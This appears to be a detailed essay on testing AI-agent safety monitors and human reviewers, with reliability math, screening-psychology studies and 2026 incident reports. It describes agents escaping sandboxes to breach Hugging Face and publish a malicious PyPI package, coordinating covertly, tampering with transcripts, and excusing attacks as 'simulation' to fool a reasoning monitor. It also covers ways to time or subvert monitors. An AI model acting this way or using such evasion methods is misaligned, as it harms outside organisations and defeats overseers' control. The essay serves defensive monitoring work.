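Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that an attacker could also plant the string in a support ticket, log or web form that an application would pass to Claude. Claude would then refuse every request until someone removed the string from the conversation. Frichette notes that users could do this to stop a compliance bot from checking them. A monitor built on Claude would have had the same weakness, because any transcript containing the string would have produced a refusal instead of a verdict. Frichette reports that the string no longer worked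 as of May 2026, and Anthropic's current documentation doesn't include such a string.

The current version does warn that refusals arrive as successful responses, so a team that watches only its error rate won't see them. In a batch job, Anthropic returns a refused request as "succeeded". A monitor that scores transcripts in overnight batches could therefore get refusals on the most dangerous ones without recording an error.

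Other providers' pages leave the choice of test input to the developer, and each has a detail worth knowing:

- OpenAI's *Safety checks* gives no test string, and real dangerous requests make a poor substitute. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning, and if they continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off access to the model. A daily test could lock the team out in about a week.
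- In AWS's *Test your guardrail*, developers type their own prompts into a test window. By default, the window uses the working draft of the guardrail, so a test can pass while the deployed version is broken.
- Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* uses a placeholder for the unsafe text in its examples. But the replies state, for each filter, whether it ran and, separately, whether it found anything. A team can check the first field on every real request, and so tell a clean result from a filter that never ran.

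Microsoft comes closest to a standard test. For ordinary cloud services, it provides fixed inputs, such as a web address ending in "This_Will_Generate_ASC_Alert". For AI services, *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) describes a notebook that simulates three kinds of attack and should trigger an alert for each. One is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety rules. Swift calls the notebook "the EICAR test for AI workloads".

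At least one customer could have used the notebook. In March, Bansal (2026) reported in *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts* that Microsoft's filter had blocked test jailbreaks for several days but no alerts had appeared, and asked how to check the alert pipeline from end to end. Neither of the two published answers mentioned the notebook. The cause is unknown and may have been a simple configuration error. Still, a team that had tested only whether the filter blocked the prompts would have concluded that everything worked.

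### How long a dead monitor goes unnoticed

Emergency shutdown systems have the same problem, because nobody notices a stuck valve until it needs to close. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, defines a proof test as a periodic test for such hidden failures. The interval between proof tests largely determines how much of the time a safeguard is dead without anyone knowing.

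Suppose a monitor fails silently at an average rate of *L* failures per day, and a full test every *T* days finds any failure. A failure is equally likely to happen at any time between two tests, so on average the monitor has been dead for half an interval, *T*/2 days, when the test finds it. Multiplying the number of failures per day by the dead days per failure gives

$$\text{average share of time dead} \approx \frac{L\,T}{2}$$

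If a monitor fails silently once every 200 days on average, it is dead for about 30/(2 × 200) = 7.5% of the time with monthly tests and 0.25% with daily tests. This formula slightly overstates the share because a dead monitor can't fail again before the next test. The exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−*LT*))/(*LT*), where *L* is the failure rate and *T* is the time between tests. For monthly tests it is 7.1%, and the two formulas give close results whenever *LT* is small.

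If violations come at random times, the fraction of time the monitor is dead is also the chance that it is dead when a violation occurs. A monitor that is dead 7.5% of the time and misses 10% of violations when it works misses about 17% overall (0.075 + 0.925 × 0.10).

#### Tests that reach only some failures

A daily signal won't reveal every kind of failure. It may still raise an alert after the classifier has stopped recognising some other type of violation, for example. The share of failures that a test can reveal is its proof-test coverage, *c*. If a partial test runs every *T*₁ days and a full test every *T*₂ days, each part of the failures has its own interval:

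$$\text{average share of time dead} \approx \frac{c\,L\,T_1}{2} + \frac{(1-c)\,L\,T_2}{2}$$

With a daily test that reaches 80% of failures and a full test every 180 days, the first term is 0.2% and the second is 9.0%. The monitor is dead 9.2% of the time, and nearly all of that comes from the 20% of failures that the daily test can't reach. A monthly full test with no daily test would leave the monitor dead less of the time.

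| Partial test | Full test | Share of time dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every 30 days | 7.5% |
| Daily, reaches 80% | Every 180 days | 9.2% |
| Hourly, reaches 80% | Every 180 days | 9.0% |
| Daily, reaches 95% | Every 180 days | 2.5% |
| Daily, reaches 80% | Every 30 days | 1.7% |

Sending the signal more often achieves almost nothing here. The team would do better to widen the daily test or run the full one more often. For an agent monitor, a full test would send every planted violation and benign twin along every route, and would also inject the faults described above.

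The 80% is invented, but a team could estimate its own figure by breaking a copy of the pipeline in fifty ways and counting how many the daily signal reveals. This is mutation testing with the daily signal as the test suite. Breaks that happen often should count for more than rare ones.

### Which assumptions hold for a classifier

The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, as they roughly do for valves and sensors in mid-life. IEC 61508 uses such rates only for random hardware failures, and handles software faults through requirements on how engineers develop and check the software. A classifier, which doesn't wear out, usually breaks because someone has changed the model, the prompt, the threshold or the log format.

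Suppose a team changes its monitor every ten days and one change in twenty silently breaks it. The monitor then fails once every 200 days on average, and how long a monthly test leaves a failure unnoticed depends on its timing. If the test always runs just before a change, failures last 20 days on average and the monitor is dead 10% of the time. If it runs just after a change, the figures are 10 days and 5%. Testing immediately after every change brings the dead time close to zero with a tenth as many tests as a daily schedule. The team should still run a daily test as well, because a provider may change a model without telling anyone.

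This estimate also assumes that the team repairs the monitor promptly, which may not happen. If a repair takes a week and the monitor fails once every 200 days, repairs add downtime equal to 3.5% of the time. That is fourteen times the 0.25% during which a failure goes unnoticed with daily testing. The team can avoid running agents unmonitored during a repair by pausing them, or by sending their actions to people for approval, until the monitor works again.

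Tests can also cause faults, as Anthropic's string did, or gradually make their own results unreliable. If a monitor keeps a running risk score, as the ledger did, a test account that commits a planted violation every day might eventually be flagged on its history alone, even if the classifier had stopped working. Using fresh test accounts avoids this.

A classifier's verdicts vary too, so a working monitor may sometimes miss the test signal. If it flags the signal 99% of the time, a daily test falsely indicates a failure about once every 100 days, twice as often as the monitor really fails. Sending the signal again after a miss removes most of these false alarms if the misses are independent. The team should still record the first miss, because a monitor that often misses the first signal may be getting worse.

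Gradual decline is the hardest case for the formula, which treats a monitor as either working or dead. A classifier whose recall has fallen from 90% to 60% will probably still flag a blatant test signal. Recording the score the classifier gives the signal, as well as its verdict, can give some warning, since the score may drift down for weeks before it crosses the threshold. Measuring the drop in recall takes many planted violations, and a more precise estimate takes more of them.

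Violations may be more likely while the monitor is down. If a provider updates a model that powers both the agent and its monitor, the agent may start to misbehave on the day the monitor stops working. An attacker who knows when the daily signal runs can also disable the monitor just after it and have almost a full day before the next test. Sending the signal at random times makes this riskier for the attacker without requiring more tests.

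## Planted dangerous requests put to human reviewers

A test signal can confirm that an alert reached a reviewer, but the reviewer still has to recognise the violation and stop it. To test whether reviewers do this, a team can plant a dangerous request in their ordinary work and record how they respond. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least twenty years. In August 2026, Anthropic published a similar test of people approving a coding agent's commands.

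### One swapped permission prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The study also tested auto mode on the same commands.

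The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

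Both judged the same commands, so the gap can't be due to one side getting easier cases. The comparison depends only on the 806 commands where they disagreed, and auto mode was right about 800 of those.

The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same commands. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They blocked 6 (5%), so adding their blocks to auto mode's would raise the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A team that used 13.6% for a reviewer placed behind auto mode when multiplying rates across the pipeline would overstate that reviewer's contribution more than twofold.

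Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Boredom or habit could explain the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. If it didn't, the decline may instead reflect that people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

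Neither figure comes with a false-positive rate, which makes the 5% hard to interpret. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at a similar rate, they barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones late in a session. People can be more critical when a request seems worth reading, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, so even an alert user has none to review.

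The gap between people and auto mode is so wide that the study's limitations are unlikely to reverse it, but the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it hasn't published the commands or said how many different ones there were. If it reused a handful, auto mode's 89.0% covers only those few dangers in many contexts. The commands were also blatant, and auto mode does worse on real cases of overreach.

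The testers had no work of their own to lose. Some may have read the command and approved it because they thought a test environment couldn't be harmed, and the vendor's record would not distinguish them from people who never read it. A short question at the end of each session would have helped tell the two groups apart. It is also unclear how many testers could recognise a dangerous command, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "developers" in a chart caption. But people who know they are in an evaluation may be more careful than usual, so reviewers at work could do even worse.

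Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether any individual is a good reviewer, or whether people would do better if dangerous commands came up more often.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Psychologists have studied the effect of frequency in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people searching images a little like X-rayed luggage missed far more targets when targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with 20 people looking for tools among toys, fruit and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists on mammograms. The miss rates were:

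| Study | Target in 50% of images | Target in 10% | Target in 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | between 7% and 30% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, answers final | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, answers correctable | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | not tested | 30% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the target but had already pressed the key for "absent". Before corrections, the second group's miss rate for the rarest targets was 27%, much like the first group's. A reviewer who approves a command too quickly might similarly realise the mistake a moment later, so a gate could hold approved irreversible commands for a few seconds and offer an undo button. This may help only with commands that are easy to recognise. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that a chance to correct answers does not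 remove the effect in harder searches.

The mammogram study is the most relevant to professional reviewers, because it took place partly in a working clinic. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the caseload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one laboratory sitting and missed far fewer cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The two settings also differed in ways other than the frequency of cancer, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed every patient was real.

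The frequency of each kind of target matters, as well as the overall frequency of targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, human reviewers who often see reckless deletions could miss an agent tampering with its own logs if they almost never see that happen.

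Researchers disagree about what causes these misses. Hurried responses account for some, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention. Reading a single command is a different task from searching a cluttered image, so the miss rates above can't be applied directly to permission prompts. In both tasks, though, people expect the next case to be harmless.

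A reviewer who sees only what a monitor has flagged meets violations more often than one who reviews every action. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a violation, and a monitor flags 90% of violations and 0.4% of harmless actions. About 2% of the flagged actions are then violations, roughly as rare as the rarest targets in the table. If the team cuts the false-positive rate to 0.04% without losing recall, the share rises to about 18%. Fewer false alarms would save reviewers time and might also help them recognise the violations they see.

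### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports test their screeners with threat image projection, which merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag while the screener is working. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), a message appears if the screener finds the fictional weapon or fails to find it within a set time. A message also appears if the screener raises an alarm when the system has projected nothing, so the screener knows that the alarm is not part of a test.

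The system shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback and measures each screener's hit rate. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, EU rules require screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate to take extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of these images from a European airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when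 it was in a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected images also tend to do well on a certification test. A planted agent request can be unrealistic in the same way. If an agent adjusting the colours of a web page asks to delete a production database, the reviewer may notice the odd change of subject rather than the danger. A better planted request would be a dangerous variant of a command the task plausibly needs.

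Measuring an individual's hit rate also takes many trials. A screener whose true hit rate for projected weapons is 88% has about a 97% chance of scoring between 75% and 100% on 20 images, a range that includes both failing and outstanding results. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using aggregated data. A team that plants one request per reviewer each month would need years to judge an individual reviewer but could assess the whole group much sooner.

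Collecting the results can fail too. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that airports had not sent complete projection results to the national database in any of the years it examined, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. This limited the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) use of the data to improve training. In testimony about the same review, GAO added that the TSA had found the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes, which used role players, to be unreliable.

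### How planting changes the reviewers

If reviewers miss dangerous requests because such requests are rare, planting more of them should help reviewers catch the real ones. The test would then also change the performance it is supposed to measure.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 more images that all contained a T, which raised the overall frequency to 25%, and gave feedback after each of these 50. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed rare.

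But the benefit was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O. When every planted image contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at objects resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the limit. In a fourth, planting helped students find the frequently planted letter even without feedback, so the benefit seems to come mainly from people learning to expect the target.

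A team that plants only data leaks could therefore measure high recall on data leaks while its reviewers get no better at noticing deleted backups. The measured recall would be accurate for leaks as long as the tests continued, but too high for other violations, and probably too high for leaks once the tests stopped. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen trials. However, Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that in an experiment with newly trained airport screeners, the improvement carried over to a later set in which threats were rare again.

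Planting can also make people more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at telling targets from harmless cases. Chen and Howe compared double reading, in which two people check each image, with a single reader who also sees many planted targets. Planting raised the frequency of targets from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with simulated tumours, the single reader with planted targets produced more hits but also more false alarms, and was not convincingly better at telling tumours from harmless images. They had hoped to propose a clinical trial but decided against it.

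Planting blatant violations may not help reviewers catch subtle ones. *Perception in screening mammography* (2013) describes an experiment that placed two obvious cancers shortly before two subtle ones. In preliminary findings, mammogram readers located cancers no better than when the obvious ones were absent.

Reviewers therefore need planted harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, for the same reason that monitors need benign twins. Evans and colleagues' 50 normal mammograms served this purpose. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. The miss rate may have been lower in the laboratory partly because readers there were more willing to report cancer, though the difference in false-positive rates could be due to chance.

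A team can plant requests slowly to keep the distortion small. If ten reviewers each handle 200 requests a day and one request in 1,000 is a plant, the group sees two plants a day. If the true recall is around 60%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 370 plants, or roughly nine months of working days. Even this slow pace could greatly increase how often reviewers see a dangerous request, if real ones are as rare as one in 10,000.

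The team could measure the distortion by randomly splitting the reviewers into two halves, one receiving planted requests at a low rate and the other at ten times that rate. If the second group catches a much larger share of them, recall without any tests is probably lower than either group's figure. The comparison should use the same planted requests in both groups and include a few kinds that neither group sees often.

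### Running blind tests on staff

A blind test works only if reviewers can't tell which requests are planted, but they can know that the tests exist. All 14 radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study gave written consent, and a hospital ethics board approved it. None reported recognising an inserted case as it came up. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists about them. A team can announce the programme, explain who will see the results, and keep only the timing and content secret. The announcement may itself make reviewers more alert, so it should stay in place while the team relies on the measured recall.

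When reviewers catch a planted request, they need to learn quickly that it was a test. Otherwise they may alert a security team or shut down an agent over a violation that never happened. Evans and colleagues told a radiologist that a case was part of the study only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. Reviewers also need a message when they catch a real attack, because after many tests they may assume it is another test and fail to escalate it. The airport system guards against this by showing a message when a screener raises an alarm and no weapon was projected.

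Deciding when to tell a reviewer about a missed plant is harder. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, particularly after misses, because it ensures that the reviewer sees the target and may increase motivation. It also trains the reviewer on that kind of plant, so later results on that kind are less representative of performance on unfamiliar violations. A team could give immediate feedback on most plants but reserve a few kinds for measurement and give feedback on those at the end of the test period. Never telling reviewers about a miss would be worse, since they might conclude that the request they approved was acceptable.

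It would be hard to justify punishing individual reviewers for approving a planted request. In Anthropic's study, 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command, which suggests a problem with the task rather than with a few careless people. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may also start rejecting anything unfamiliar. The team can respond to poor results by reducing the number of prompts, shortening review sessions, or moving routine decisions to an automatic gate.

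Finally, the team must ensure that no answer from the reviewer can cause harm. Changing only the displayed text, as Anthropic did, keeps the dangerous command from running, but a live system must also handle the real command that the text replaced. The reviewer has not seen that command, so the gate should hold it whatever the reviewer answers, then present it as a new request. The audit log should mark the planted request as a test with a label that reviewers can't see. Otherwise, an investigator might later believe that someone authorised a destructive command.

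The software that shows reviewers a dangerous command in place of the harmless one waiting to run also needs protection. An attacker who gained control of it could do the reverse, and the reviewer would unknowingly approve a dangerous command. A safer design creates each planted request as a separate entry with no command attached, so the test software never has permission to change the text of a real request.

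## What real incidents show about monitors that stayed silent

Real incidents can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to plant a test for, though usually after the harm is done. A silent monitor may not have been running in that environment, or it may have run and missed the violation. In other cases, a monitor raises an alert or staff notice something themselves, but the agent carries on anyway. Each of these failures needs a different test, and several incidents from 2026 were published in enough detail to show which failure occurred.

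### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not allowed to use the internet or talk to one another, but they did both through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for ways to pass their tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised and about 700 took part in the attack.

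OpenAI had three kinds of safeguard that might have caught this. Its products use classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests and a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI deliberately ran the evaluation without those classifiers, because blocking requests would have hidden what the models could do.

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. These covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says the company had focused this monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads. A monitor that only reads and raises alerts would leave the scores unchanged, so the need to measure capability doesn't explain the gap.

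Conventional security monitoring of the research network was running, and it fired more than once:

| Date in 2026 | What monitors or people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response still didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged systematic probing of the network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
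| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the package server, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server and tightened access, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
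| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual requests tied to the package server's accounts | Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

On 20 July, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face's announcement. The alert that led to this discovery came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the chain of events behind the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

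### Monitors that were not running

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Irregular, an outside partner, supplied the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's usual classifiers and misuse monitoring were off, and nobody was watching the logs in real time.

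Anthropic found the three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to review 141,006 old evaluation runs. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic could have found both of its problems with one script inside the evaluation environment that tried to contact a harmless outside address controlled by the team. The attempt should have failed and raised an alert. Instead, it would have succeeded without an alert, revealing both the misconfiguration and the missing monitor. At OpenAI, a similar script could have planted a forbidden message on the package server and shown that no chain-of-thought monitor was reading the session.

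These evaluations were not routed to OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, so even perfect monitors would have caught nothing. Measuring the monitors' recall on recorded transcripts, mutating their rules, or breaking their components would not have revealed the problem, because nothing in that environment depended on them.

A planted action can expose a gap in monitoring only if it starts in an environment that isn't monitored. Someone who thinks hacking evaluations are exempt from monitoring will probably also leave them off the list of environments to test. Taking that list from the system that launches the agents, which handles every run, would be safer than taking it from the team that owns the monitors.

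Outsiders can also find gaps that staff overlook. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Monitors that ran and missed

Live examples of a miss are scarce, because a miss by itself leaves no alert to investigate. The most informative evidence comes from replays. In a later assessment, Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the three incidents:

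| Monitor | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | Caught | Caught | Mostly missed |
| A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Caught | Caught | Caught |

In the Mythos 5 case, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where Python programmers get much of their code. It repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. The reasoning-based monitor accepted this claim and concluded that no real harm was occurring. Auto mode's classifier, which by design doesn't receive the agent's prose, caught the attack. This supports withholding the prose, although the evidence is a single transcript. The reasoning-based monitor also caught the incident that auto mode mostly missed, so the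 two together would have covered all three incidents.

The classifiers in the last row of the table fired within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have blocked an honest run of the same exercise too. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The classifiers detected hacking, which was the assigned task, but the replay doesn't show that they could detect when the target became real.

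OpenAI's claim that its product safeguards would have flagged ExploitGym outputs as unsafe has the same weakness. Its preliminary tests of the model that reviews risky actions are more useful. In each run OpenAI checked, that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it would have flagged harmless ones.

To find the weakness that the Mythos 5 case exposed, a team needs planted violations that come with an excuse. It could take a transcript in which the agent attacks a real system, add reasoning that explains the attack away as a simulation, and see whether the monitor's verdict changes. The benign twin would have the same reasoning and commands, but its tool outputs would contain evidence that the target really is simulated. Planted violations without such reasoning, like those in HackBench, would probably miss this weakness. A daily test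 signal would miss it too, because the monitor would still flag a blatant violation that came without an excuse.

#### Replays with the benefit of hindsight

OpenAI reports better results from reading its agents' reasoning, where they wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the automated grader. It says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

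But during the investigation OpenAI had improved its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved, so the replay is a weak guide to how the monitor would perform on an unfamiliar incident. Apollo's test of auto mode avoided this problem by using held-out attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Given what happened on 27 June, the security team also might not have stopped the run even if it had been alerted a day earlier.

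The transcripts may not be fully reliable either. METR found that agents had successfully altered about 7% of the ones it evaluated, so in a few places the recorded command was not the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements can both be true if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR had. A team can check whether its own monitor receives an accurate record by running a known series of commands and comparing the monitor's copy with a record the agent cannot edit.

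#### A search that skipped some transcripts

In Anthropic's first review, an AI agent selected the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but it overlooked a set of them. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the overlooked set.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

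Finding the four known incidents again is a sensible check, because the search could have failed it, but four is a very small sample. A search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like. Anthropic could have learned more by hiding among the transcripts a few dozen varied synthetic incidents written by someone who wasn't working on the search.

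### Warnings that did not stop the runs

On 27 June, the early stages of OpenAI's pipeline worked. The security tool raised an alert, and the people who received it correctly traced it to agents using the package server as a message board, but they let the evaluation continue. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response didn't know the message board existed, even though other responders had already identified it.

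A hacking evaluation is supposed to produce signs of hacking, so this mistake was harder to see at the time than it is in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had looked into and rightly dismissed. If harmless evaluations set off the same tool every week, letting one more continue was an ordinary decision. Other people had the information that would have justified stopping the run, such as the internal team's observation in May.

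A drill could have exposed this. The team would give on-call staff two alerts of the same type, one from an evaluation working as intended and one from an evaluation whose agents had left their permitted environment. Good responders would stop only the second. The drill should also record how long they took, whether the stop command ended every run, and whether the next shift knew what had happened. To test the route that failed in May, a researcher could report a staged observation through the usual channels while someone checks whether it reaches the people who can stop a run.

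Any test that ends when the alert arrives would have been falsely reassuring here. A watchdog alert on 27 June would have correctly confirmed that the path from tool to responder was working.

### Detection that worked

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then agents had run their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. A test that counted only whether the defenders detected the attack would record a success in both cases, while one that measured time to detection would rate them lower.

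The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident during hacking exercises in which it deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI (2026) reports that the evaluation began on 25 July and that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. It later identified 19 events in which agents had exceeded the scope of the exercise, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

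A monitor that watches data transfers can work without interpreting an agent's motives, and an agent can't persuade it to ignore a violation. But it can detect a violation only if an unusual amount or kind of data moves. One of the two events with GPT-5.6 Sol included registering accounts with outside companies, which need not involve much data. It isn't clear from OpenAI's account which of the 19 events set off the alarm. AISI may have found the less conspicuous events only because a more conspicuous one led it to investigate.

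A suitable test for such a monitor would plant forbidden actions of several sizes, from a large download to a single short request. The monitor would pass a test with only the large download, which would make the team overconfident in it. Measuring response time from when the planted action runs would also help. AISI responded quickly, taking an hour from detection to containment, but the agents may have had up to three days before detection.

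At OpenAI, AISI and PyPI, conventional security monitoring detected the incidents, rather than a monitor built for AI agents. This is weak evidence that conventional monitoring is better, since these organizations mostly hadn't been running monitors built for agents. But it does suggest keeping both kinds. The conventional tools didn't use the agents' reasoning, so the excuse that misled Anthropic's monitor couldn't have affected them.

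### What the companies have added

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for when nobody responds.

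The new rule for responders may be the most valuable of these changes. In June, staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who are unsure about a severe alert pause the run, so the human stage fails closed as well. The disruption will depend on how many false alarms the monitor produces, and OpenAI hasn't published that figure. If most pauses are unnecessary, staff may start declaring alerts false too readily.

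OpenAI describes automated probers and decoy tripwires that regularly check whether its controls work. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments, and it plans to make this kind of testing continuous. The probers sound similar to scheduled test signals, but most of the testing concerns whether agents can get out of their environment. OpenAI's plan doesn't mention planting violations to measure the chain-of-thought monitors, injecting faults into them, or running drills for responders. After what happened in June, drills seem the most obvious addition.

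*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built to detect attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. It built them after those incidents, so they need testing on incidents that happened elsewhere.

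### A survey of silent failures

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tries to estimate how often monitors stay silent, which individual cases can't show. Bajaj finds that 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the incident through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

The 36 incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. Bajaj sorted them by type of failure:

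| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Measurement, such as a benchmark that no longer reflects quality | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure, such as an outage | 4 | 0 |
| Unannounced change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

The five measurement failures are silent by definition, because a failure counts as one only if the system that should have revealed it was broken. Without them, the share of silent failures falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

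Bajaj labelled every incident alone. A second person checked a sample of 20 and agreed on the type of failure in all of them, but this agreement did not cover whether the incidents were silent. Bajaj also notes that the share barely changes, to 52%, when 14 synthetic incidents are included, but this adds little support because Bajaj constructed those incidents.

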